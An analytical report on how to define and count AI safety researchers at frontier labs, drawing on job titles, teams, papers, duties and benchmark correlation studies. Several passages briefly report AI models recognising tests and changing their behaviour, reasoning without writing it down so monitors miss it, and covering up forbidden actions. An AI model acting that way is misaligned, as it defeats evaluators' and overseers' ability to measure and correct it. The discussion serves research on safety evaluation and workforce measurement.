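Red-teamers seem to have a strong claim to be counted as safety researchers, since a lab can't tell whether a safeguard works until someone tries to defeat it. Delaney and colleagues treat safety evaluations as a separate research category and divide them into tests of what harm a model can do and tests of whether it tends to do harm.

The harms that red-teamers look for vary widely, though. One red-teamer may check whether a model can help design a biological weapon, and another whether a chatbot will tell offensive jokes that embarrass its maker. The quality of the tests varies too. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to make their evaluations too easy, so that their systems are less likely to fail. A headcount of safety researchers can therefore include people who run easy tests, even though their work adds very little to safety.

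Repeating known attacks is routine work rather than research, but it can still be useful. New software tools or new tricks for misuse can make an existing model more dangerous than it was at release, so an old test may produce a different result. A test can also become less informative as models improve. ifanr reports that Robinson worries models may be clever enough to recognise a test and disguise their behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini instead behaved worse in some tests when it recognised them, because it treated them as measures of its strategic ability. In either case, the score is a poor guide to how the model would act in real use.

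Shah and Farquhar's team has responded by building tests of whether models would commit sabotage, based on situations that models met in real deployment. A red-teamer who invents such a test does research on severe risk and belongs in both counts, while someone who only runs the finished test on each new model belongs only in the broad count.

### The case of David Robinson

Robinson's former job shows why an analyst should ask about harms and functions separately. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) calls him a safety lead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as an employee focused on AI safety who had led transparency work on the safety team. Reuters calls him a safety employee. All three place him in safety, but none identifies him as a researcher.

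His duties are more informative than his label. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft the company's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters. These reports tell the public which dangers the company tested for and what it found. The framework sets out how OpenAI tracks catastrophic risks and protects against them, so the harms he worked on are severe enough to count even under a narrow definition of safety.

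It is much less clear whether the job was research. Overseeing a report may consist of collecting other people's results, checking them and explaining them to the public, which matters for accountability but doesn't create much new knowledge. It could also involve telling evaluators that their tests don't support their conclusions and deciding what they should test next, which would be closer to directing research. Reuters reports that he helped draft the framework, while ifanr reports that he led the drafting of the current version. If he worked out how dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back, he was doing original intellectual work, but if he edited a colleague's thresholds, he probably wasn't.

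A broad count should clearly include Robinson, but a narrow count of researchers should leave him out unless there is evidence that he designed tests or thresholds himself. Leaving him out is a little uncomfortable, because he oversaw 12 safety reports and presumably knew more about how OpenAI handles severe risks than many of the researchers who would count.

Robinson also thinks labs lack whole kinds of safety expertise. According to ifanr, he wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. Constantin quotes him on the careful planning found in nuclear plants: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." If OpenAI hired a nuclear engineer to design backup systems and shutdown procedures, a search for alignment researchers would miss that person. A broad count should include the engineer, best grouped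 with the security staff who contain models.

### Harms against functions

The table applies these judgements to a narrow count of researchers and a broad count of all safety staff. The middle column covers large-scale harms that are less than severe, such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud. Robinson's known duties put him in the row for rules, frameworks and safety reports, in the column for severe or existential risk.

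The broad count includes 26 cells and the narrow count includes 5, so a lab with the same number of people in every cell would have a broad count about five times its narrow count. The ratio at a real lab could be much higher or lower, depending mostly on how many people review accounts and how many do technical research.

| Function | Severe or existential risk | Other large-scale misuse and accidents | Present-day harms |
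|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and other technical safety research | Narrow and broad | Broad only | Broad only |
| Trust and safety: inventing detection methods | Narrow and broad | Broad only | Broad only |
| Trust and safety: reviewing and closing accounts | Broad only | Broad only | Broad only |
| Policy: research on governing AI | Narrow and broad | Broad only | Broad only |
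| Policy: writing behaviour rules, frameworks and safety reports | Broad only | Broad only | Broad only |
| Policy: representing the company to governments | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Security: inventing ways to protect or contain models | Narrow and broad | Broad only | Broad only |
| Security: running standard protections | Broad only | Broad only | Neither (ordinary company security) |
| Red-teaming: inventing attacks and tests | Narrow and broad | Broad only | Broad only |
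| Red-teaming: repeating known tests | Broad only | Broad only | Broad only |

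## Why a safety title can belong to capabilities work

Counting alignment researchers as safety researchers assumes that their work mostly reduces risk. A sceptic could argue against trusting their job titles like this:

1. A title records a person's team or aim, not the effect of their work.
2. Some alignment work makes models more useful.
3. Work whose main effect is to make models more useful is capabilities work.
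4. So a safety title doesn't show that someone's work is mostly safety work.

The argument has a gap, because a method that makes models more useful could still do much more for safety. The sceptic also needs to show that usefulness is sometimes the main effect. That still wouldn't show that many people with safety titles do capabilities work, let alone most.

### What a title records

A company usually chooses a job title before the work has had any effect, and the work can change afterwards. Suppose a lab hires an alignment researcher to study deception, then asks them to help with a launch. The researcher keeps the same title but spends the next year making the model better at following long instructions. A title can also change while the work stays the same, such as when a company merges its safety and research teams, as OpenAI has done.

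Published research has a similar problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe "safety by association", the habit of treating whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher releases as safety research. They think some of these papers would pass for ordinary capabilities research if they were framed differently and had other authors. This is their impression, not a measurement, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

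A job title is still decent evidence of what someone works on. Someone hired to find dangerous behaviour in models is much more likely to be doing that than an engineer picked at random from the company. It makes sense to start from the title, then reclassify the person if there is better evidence about their work.

### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known alignment method that also makes models more useful. It begins with a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. If someone asks such a model how to boil an egg, it may respond with more cooking questions, because many web pages list questions.

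Developers first have people write good answers to sample requests, then train the model to imitate those answers. The model then writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank the answers to each request from best to worst.

The developers use these rankings to train another model, called a reward model, to score any answer. In the usual version, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices.

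Finally, the original model answers more requests. The reward model scores these answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually lower the score if the model drifts too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to write strange answers that score well but that people would dislike.

Training a model on people's rankings of its answers can make it safer or more useful, depending on which answers they rank higher. The model learns to refuse a request for a nerve gas recipe when people rank refusing above answering, and it learns to write better code when they rank working code above broken code.

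OpenAI showed how much more useful the method could make a model when it released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, in early 2022. The company's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also made up facts less often and wrote less toxic text when told to be respectful, but it showed no clear improvement on bias. OpenAI made it the default model for developers who paid to use its systems.

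InstructGPT is strong evidence that alignment work can greatly improve a product, but weaker evidence that it makes models more intelligent. GPT-3 probably had most of the relevant abilities already, but users had trouble getting at them. Training from feedback lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, such as translation, and OpenAI mixed in some of the original pretraining to limit the damage. Whether this was capabilities work depends partly on whether "capability" means what a model could do in principle or what users can easily get it to do. The second matters more for sales, and probably for misuse, since criminals also want a model that follows instructions.

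Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that training models on users' preferences about tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code can make them more intelligent in general, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested that researchers could instead model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. That would make the work easier to recognise as safety research, but a company that sells a coding assistant would still need to train it to write good code.

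Developers now routinely train chatbots on feedback, which often comes from AI models instead of people. This training teaches chatbots to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and keep a consistent manner. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists both safety and product goals for one team, which develops ways to train the company's model, Claude, to be harmless and honest but also helpful, and designs its persona. Two people on such a team could have the same title while one teaches Claude to refuse requests for help with bioweapons and the other makes it a more pleasant assistant.

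Nobody has solved alignment with these methods. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in September 2026 that researchers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Such methods may improve behavior enough to make a good product without removing the most serious risks.

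Research on supervising models can also improve products. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team studied how AI could help people check the facts in a model's answers. Shah and Farquhar report that showing people evidence gathered by an AI helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. The research matters for safety because people will need help supervising models that know more than they do, but it would also be useful to a company that only wanted a more accurate chatbot.

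Research on how AI affects its users is similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies Claude's effects on people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, and uses the findings to improve the company's products. The team's work could include both research on a present-day harm, such as finding that Claude made lonely users more isolated, and product research, such as finding that users wanted shorter answers.

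### When usefulness is the main effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring how much a method improves safety relative to general capabilities. A method that raises a model's score on a safety test may also make the model more capable. The effect on overall risk is then less clear, because a more capable model may avoid some mistakes but can also do more damage. They therefore advise researchers to report a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and to aim for more safety than ordinary progress would have brought.

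Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point on a capabilities test comes with 0.8 points on a safety test. A method that adds 10 points of capability and 8 points of safety makes the model no safer than you would expect from its capabilities (10 × 0.8 = 8). If the method added only 2 points of capability, the same safety gain would be 6.4 points more than expected (8 − 2 × 0.8).

This kind of gain is possible in anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in a model's training data. Image models that recognise objects more accurately also tend to be better at this, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that researchers can improve anomaly detection without making a model much more accurate.

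Work that improves both safety and capabilities can still be safety work, and its usefulness may be part of how it reduces risk. Shah and Farquhar's team developed a training method that optimises a model only for the short term, so it has no incentive to exploit flaws in its reward through a long series of steps. The model can still carry out long plans because it is rewarded for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later. Without that reward, the method would be less competitive and companies would be less likely to use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly write that reducing the cost of safety features makes developers more likely to include them.

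This reply is convincing when the safety gain is large, but much less so when the gain is small, because companies will adopt almost anything that improves their products. A method that makes a chatbot much better at programming and slightly more honest is mainly capabilities work, even if an alignment team invented it.

Capabilities work can also make models safer, so a project doesn't count as safety work just because it contributes to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pretraining can make models more reliable on unusual inputs, and that a model that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that more powerful AI is needed to make future AI safer. If contributing to safety in these ways were enough, almost everyone who trains models at OpenAI could count as a safety researcher.

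Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the claim that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term problems. They replied that safety researchers already had plenty of neglected problems to work on and could wait for the rest of the field to build better models. Some dangers appear only in powerful models, but a researcher can study such a model without having helped to make it powerful.

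Classifying work by its main effect therefore seems right, but there is no agreed way to weigh the effects. If a method makes a model 8 points better at refusing to help with weapons and 12 points better at programming, someone still has to judge how much harm the refusals prevent before deciding which effect matters more.

### The Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure safety separately from capabilities. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting research as a safety advance when it doesn't improve safety disproportionately relative to capabilities. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both this study and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, so the two aren't independent support for the same view.

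To give each model a capabilities score, Ren and colleagues collected results from 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They put the results on a common scale, then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the combination of results that differed most between models. Each model's capabilities score was its value on this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in results among the study's 26 chat models.

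They then ranked the models by capabilities and by their scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they have little relationship. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

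| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| People's preferences between two models | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
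| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting automatically generated attacks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capabilities. A company could improve its results on these just by training a larger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. On other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

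A benchmark's research area didn't reliably predict whether its scores rose with capabilities. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both belong to machine ethics, but scores rose with capabilities on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of what is right, and not on MACHIAVELLI, which tests behavior in games. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the study, had helped create ETHICS, so the findings also counted against his own earlier work.

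Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a bias benchmark as a measure of safety when its scores have a 76.8% correlation with general capabilities. The benchmark's creators designed those questions as a comparison for a harder set in which the correct answer is unclear. This example supports the concern about misleading publicity, but it doesn't show that the people working on bias at Google were doing capabilities work.

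A correlation across models is weak evidence of what a particular researcher achieved. Someone studying oversight might use GPQA to test whether a person can judge a model's answers better with help from another AI. If the model stays the same, its knowledge of science can't explain an improvement in the person's judgement. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can avoid the problem by testing methods on one fixed model, but they think people often ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

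MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly reward helpful answers, so better models can be expected to do well on them. A researcher looking for hidden goals in a model would have little use for either. The study left out research on transparency and on hidden flaws planted in models because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks. It therefore provides little evidence about interpretability staff, and its finding about half of the benchmarks doesn't support the same claim about half of the safety researchers.

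Later models also show that safety can improve or worsen as capabilities increase. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although their failures can be more serious. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading what the model writes. OpenAI also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Research on monitoring therefore seems less likely than research on following instructions to be capabilities work labelled as safety.

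### Three tests for a doubtful job

An intention test classifies a project by why someone chose it. It suits research on future dangers, whose benefits may take years to appear, but people can give a safety reason for almost anything. An effect test classifies work by what it did to safety and to capabilities. This is harder to fake but requires measurements that outsiders often lack. A commercial test classifies work by whether the company would have paid for it even if it cared only about profit.

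Google DeepMind's Deep Alignment group, which puts its methods into Gemini, is a good case for these tests. It passes the intention test fairly easily, since it chooses projects that it expects to carry over to future models. Shah and Farquhar explain that today's choices may affect how well developers can align later models, and that near-future models might do AI research themselves. If that happened soon, there would be little time to develop a separate method for more advanced systems.

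The group's published work also seems to be mainly about safety. Besides its research on supervised fine-tuning, it has studied why simple filtering of training examples fails to make Gemini safer, and it has trained models on artificial documents meant to teach them good principles. An effect test would compare versions of Gemini trained with and without the group's methods, on both safety and general capabilities. If the methods mainly made Gemini better at programming, the group's good intentions wouldn't be enough for this to count as safety work.

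The results of the commercial test are more mixed. Google would want Gemini to behave well even if nobody there worried about extinction, because customers don't want an unpredictable assistant. But it would have less reason to choose methods for their likely effect on much more advanced models. Overall, the group's researchers belong in a narrow count, but an FTE figure should exclude the time they spend on ordinary product problems.

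Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. For years its main aim was to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

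Anthropic's team passes the intention test both before and after this change, since it has moved to more immediate safety problems. The new work probably does better on the effect test. A monitor that catches a model covering up a forbidden action has a clear safety benefit and doesn't by itself make the model more capable. Finding out why a model misbehaved could also help developers fix a product, but the same is true of most accident investigations.

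The team's old work does better under the commercial test. A company has a clear business reason to investigate when its model attacks real computer systems, but much less reason to pay for a complete theory of neural networks. A strict commercial test would be a strange way to decide who works on safety, because safety research would count for less as soon as it became useful enough for a profit-seeking company to want it.

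The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability company. OpenAI might have wanted better monitors, better products or both, so the talks alone don't show whether Goodfire's researchers do safety work.

The commercial test is more useful for judging how much a company does beyond its own business interests. Suppose a lab has 40 safety researchers and would employ 30 of them anyway to keep customers happy. Only the other 10 jobs show that the company is giving up profit for safety. A critic who wants to know how seriously the lab takes the risk of extinction may care more about those 10, but anyone measuring how much safety research gets done should count all 40.

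The tests can also give conflicting results for one person. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a grant-maker, where he researched powerful AI, to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. His aim is safety, but any chatbot company would want someone to design an appealing character. As with other people who write behaviour rules, whether he counts as a safety researcher depends on which rules he writes and whether he tests their effects. Still, his stated purpose makes it reasonable to include him in a broad count.

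For most doubtful jobs, the effect test seems best if there are good measurements. Otherwise, an analyst can rely on the intention test if the safety purpose has visibly shaped the choice of projects. The commercial test shouldn't exclude anyone by itself.

### Safety work under other titles

Counting by title can also leave out people who do safety work in other jobs. According to Shah and Farquhar, putting probes that detect misuse into Gemini was complicated because it affected many parts of the software that runs the model. An infrastructure engineer who spent six months on this would have been doing safeguards work, probably without "safety" in their title.

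For Google's assessments of severe risks, partner teams researched how to test whether models can manipulate people harmfully or help with cyberattacks. A list of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team's members would omit the people who did this work, even though a narrow count of safety researchers should include many of them.

People who design models can affect safety through ordinary technical choices. Shah and Farquhar's team developed a measure of how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and used related ideas to study a model with an unusual design. An engineer in pretraining who used such results to choose a design whose reasoning people could monitor would be doing safety work. But if the engineer chose the same design because it was cheaper to run, the safety benefit would be a side effect, and it would be generous to count the engineer as a safety researcher.

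Measuring capabilities can be safety work. The Google DeepMind team and the research group Epoch developed a way to combine many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's overall capabilities. The team mainly wanted to detect when progress was speeding up, and also uses the estimate to decide which models most need a risk assessment. Someone with a title such as "capabilities evaluator" could therefore work entirely on safety.

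The people omitted this way could outnumber those wrongly included. A lab might have 50 people with safety titles, 10 of whom mostly improve the product, and another 25 people with ordinary engineering titles who spend most of their time on safeguards. Counting by title would give 50 safety staff, while counting by main duties would give 65 (50 − 10 + 25). Removing the 10 without adding the 25 would give 40, which is further from 65 than the original count.

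### Jacob Coxon and concern about extinction

Being worried about AI is also different from working on safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving up what could have been a lot of money is good evidence that he was sincerely worried.

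*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) also places him on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining mainly makes models more capable, so he belongs in neither a narrow nor a broad count of AI safety researchers, unless he was doing something unusual, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the training data.

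The news coverage makes this easy to miss. Nolan's article calls Coxon a researcher in its headline and an engineer in its first sentence, and either could be right for someone who does pretraining research. Newton calls another Anthropic employee, who resigned in February, "a fellow safety researcher", which seems to make Coxon one too. A reader counting departures from safety jobs could easily include him by mistake.

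Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The two had similar fears, but Hubinger's job is to work on the problem. An engineer who thought extinction was nearly impossible would also be a safety researcher if their job was building ways to detect dangerous models.

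Worry about AI is also too common at the labs to distinguish safety staff from other employees. Nolan reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. That is about three and a half times the 373 safety staff that Olson counted at four companies, though the signers came from a different set of companies. Many of them presumably build the models they are worried about.

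Even the intention test could count too many people as safety researchers if it accepted a company's general mission as a reason. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are trying to build superintelligence first because they don't trust their rivals to be as responsible. By that reasoning, someone who makes Claude more powerful is helping to prevent a disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a similar argument and found it "highly dubious" that a company could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They also doubted that racing would reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety research. The intention test should therefore apply to the particular project. By that standard, Coxon's resignation didn't reduce the number of safety researchers at Anthropic.

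## Classifying people from titles, teams, papers and job duties

Outsiders can't watch people at a lab work, so they rely on indirect evidence to count safety researchers. A title rule classifies people by their job titles, a team rule by their teams, an authorship rule by their published papers, and a duties rule by their job duties. Each rule leads to different errors, some of which an analyst can correct.

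### Job titles

To apply a title rule, an analyst collects the job titles of a lab's staff, usually from LinkedIn profiles, chooses words that indicate a safety job, and counts the people whose titles contain those words. This is quick enough to do for thousands of people, and another analyst can repeat it.

LinkedIn does something similar for whole countries, according to *LinkedIn data*, a note on the OECD's AI website. The company groups its members' titles into about 15,000 occupations, then merges those into about 3,600 jobs, ignoring seniority. It treats a job as an "AI job" if people in that job tend to list AI skills on their profiles, and it counts everyone with that job as "AI talent", whatever they actually do. The results also depend on who uses the site. Except for India, the OECD's sample includes only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force. Coverage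 matters for a single lab too, because a lab whose researchers avoid LinkedIn will seem to employ fewer of them.

The results of a job-title search depend heavily on the search words. Anthropic's *Join our team* page has listed "ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards", "Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards" and "Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science". A search for "safety" misses all three. Adding "safeguards" and "alignment" finds them, but also finds "ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards", whose holder may be a technician rather than a researcher under the OECD's definitions.

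A title search can also include people whose work has nothing to do with AI risk. OpenAI's *Environmental Health & Safety Lead* works on data-centre construction, with duties concerning high-voltage equipment, lifting and confined spaces. An automatic search for "safety" will include this job unless someone reads the posting and removes it.

The people a title rule misses are harder to notice. They include everyone whose profile says only "member of technical staff", and people whose more specific titles don't mention safety. For example, Anthropic has advertised for a research engineer on its Model Evaluations team, a title with no obvious safety word, to design tests of both capabilities and safety and work closely with alignment researchers.

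### Teams

A team rule counts the members of every unit that does safety work. The analyst needs staff pages, team announcements or a statement from someone inside the company. Kolter's figure of about 200 at OpenAI is roughly this kind of count, since he described groups of staff rather than individuals. The rule works well when titles are vague, because a member of technical staff on an alignment team still counts. But labs seldom publish full member lists, so an outsider often knows which teams exist but not how large they are.

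A team's name can also cover very different jobs. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) describes a job building systems that detect misuse and researching automated red-teaming. Its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) describes a "deeply operational role" managing the people and procedures used to review child abuse material. Counting everyone in Safeguards as a safety researcher would correctly include the engineer but wrongly include the enforcement analyst.

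Classifying people by the company's own departments is even less accurate. Anthropic lists the engineer's job under "AI Research & Engineering" and the enforcement job under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Counting everyone in Safeguards would include the person who manages reviews but omit the person who does research on misuse. Counting everyone in the research department instead would include people who work on pretraining.

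It's also risky to exclude everyone who works on one stage of model development. An analyst who classed all pretraining staff as capabilities staff, for example, would miss anyone hired for OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* job, which is on the Safety Systems team. That researcher would measure unsafe behaviour in models early in training and look for training data that makes them safer.

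A team rule also omits people who do safety work elsewhere in the company, and its results can change when the company reorganises. It is most useful when the analyst has a reliable headcount for a team and some idea of the mix of jobs on it.

### Papers

An authorship rule takes more steps. The analyst collects papers, decides which are about safety, decides which authors work at the lab, and sets a minimum number of papers and a time period. Because the result is a list of names, others can check it more easily than most published totals.

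Deciding which papers are about safety is a large task in itself. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The first pass kept anything that might be relevant, because later passes could remove papers but not recover them. It found 3,172 possible safety papers, and a more careful pass confirmed 2,182 of them. Silva's definition covers highly capable systems and excludes most work on making ordinary models reliable, so a broader definition would have kept more papers.

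Analysts also disagree about which papers belong to a company. Delaney and colleagues included a paper if it was on the company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a paper industry-affiliated if an AI company published it or more than half of its authors work for one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) divides credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of the authors.

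Suppose a paper appears only on a preprint site and has four authors, and the first author and one other work at OpenAI. Delaney and colleagues would count it as an OpenAI paper, and Strauss and colleagues would count it as half an OpenAI paper. Bengio and colleagues would not count it as an industry paper, because two of four is not a majority. These rules suit a count of papers, but a count of people should include only the two who work at OpenAI, whichever rule the analyst used to find the paper.

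Outside co-authors are common enough to affect paper counts. Across five AI companies, Strauss and colleagues found 2,157 papers on generative AI with at least one company author, but only 1,527 after splitting credit with outside co-authors. They also allowed only one affiliation per author and gave priority to the institutions they were studying, so a professor who worked part-time at one of the companies could count entirely as company staff.

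The number of papers required to count someone as a safety researcher can change the total several-fold. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) classified people around the world who had written conference papers on AI safety and ethics. It found 9,634 people whose work was purely about safety, but only 1,233 had written at least two of the papers. The other 8,401 might include students who helped with one project, specialists from other fields, and full-time safety researchers who had just started. Requiring two papers excludes many casual contributors, but also new staff at a lab that is hiring quickly.

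The authorship rule's worst omissions are people whose work never becomes a paper. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep safety research secret because it would also help competitors, or may not want to write it up. OpenAI tells applicants for an alignment oversight job that they will produce publishable research "when results advance the broader science of alignment", which implies that some results won't qualify.

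Conference papers are an especially poor guide to who works in some specialities. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 761 were mainly about interpretability and only 11 about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Labs employ whole teams for such evaluations, but much of their work goes into safety reports and internal decisions. Classifying people by conference authorship would therefore identify interpretability researchers much more easily than evaluators.

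Publication databases also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, and had to collect them from the company's website. An analyst using OpenAlex alone would count no safety researchers at Anthropic. Author lists also lag behind employment, because a paper may appear after an author has left the lab, and new hires may not have published yet.

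### Duties

A duties rule classifies people by the work they do. The analyst reads job postings, biographies, talks and interviews, then judges whether the work is research and whether it is about safety. Of the four rules, this one is closest to what most people mean by a safety researcher. It is also the slowest to apply, and most staff at a lab have no public description of their work.

Job postings are the most plentiful source, but they describe jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, point out that one listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. They found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, but those percentages don't show what share of either company's staff did research. The mix of openings can also change much faster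 than the mix of staff. Sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year.

A job posting may also describe the job poorly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in April 2026 that employers don't advertise every job, that some advertised jobs aren't meant to be filled, and that the text may come from a standard template or a wish list. A lab that wants idealistic applicants also has a reason to emphasise safety in its postings.

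Even so, job postings can identify safety researchers whom the other rules would miss. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role involves training AI agents to take fewer harmful actions, but doesn't require experience in safety or alignment. Someone who came to it from ordinary machine learning could have no safety papers, and perhaps a profile that says only "member of technical staff".

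The most sensible approach is to find candidates through titles, teams and author lists, then decide each case by job duties. Silva classifies papers in much the same way, with a generous first pass and a stricter second one. Some analysts instead combine these sources informally and choose a number by intuition, which may work for a rough estimate, but nobody else can check it.

### CSET's count of AI developers

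*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a CSET study of the American workforce, is a good model of a documented rule for classifying people by their job duties. The study was designed to count people who build AI systems without including everyone who uses AI at work. It classifies jobs by whether the role contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems and whether it requires technical AI knowledge, skills or abilities.

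| Contributes directly to AI development? | Requires AI skills: yes | Requires AI skills: maybe | Requires AI skills: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Include | Include | Include |
| Maybe | Include | Exclude | Exclude |
| No | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |

The table is much more useful than a definition alone because it settles doubtful cases in advance. It also differs from CSET's written definition, which requires both a direct contribution and specialised skills. By the table's rules, someone who clearly contributes to development counts even without AI skills, which is why a project manager on a technical AI team can count while an administrator of cloud databases doesn't.

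Experts used the table to label 1,023 job postings by hand, and judged 230 of them to be AI development jobs. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita then wrote more than 60 labelling functions, simple rules that a computer can apply to many postings. One treats the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" as evidence of AI development, and another treats the title "attorney" as evidence against it. Others use a language model to check the main duties, so a business analyst who helps develop an AI product counts but one who builds dashboards doesn't.

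The functions sometimes conflict, so software weighed their agreements and disagreements to give each of 50,000 postings a provisional label. CSET used those labels to train a classifier, a model that predicts yes or no for each posting. It then tested the classifier on 108 more postings labelled by hand and reported an F1 score of 91.7%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. For AI development postings, precision was 86.0% and recall was 95.6%, so F1 was 90.5%. For the other postings, F1 was 92.6%.

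CSET's text and results table give different counts for the test. According to the text, 45 of the 108 postings were AI development jobs, but the table lists 63 AI development jobs and 45 others. The text is almost certainly right, because finding 43 of 45 jobs gives the reported recall of 95.6%, and no whole number out of 63 does. The other percentages then imply that the classifier got 99 of the 108 postings right, or 91.7%, which matches the accuracy given in CSET's April post.

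A score on 108 test postings is weaker evidence about the full count than it seems. The classifier wrongly flagged 7 of the 63 postings that weren't for AI development, or 11%. At that rate it would have flagged more than 50 million of the 484.6 million postings it later processed, but it flagged only 1.6 million. The test postings were presumably much harder to classify than average, since CSET drew some of them from postings that mentioned AI or machine learning. The error rate across all postings must be far lower, but even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 480,000 mistakes, or 30% of the postings it flagged.

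Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI developers in each occupation by multiplying the number of people in it by the share of its job postings that were for AI development. If 52% of data scientist postings are for AI development, they assume that 52% of data scientists are AI developers. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this assumption for AI roles. The assumption would be even riskier at a single fast-growing lab, where the open jobs may differ a lot from the jobs people already have.

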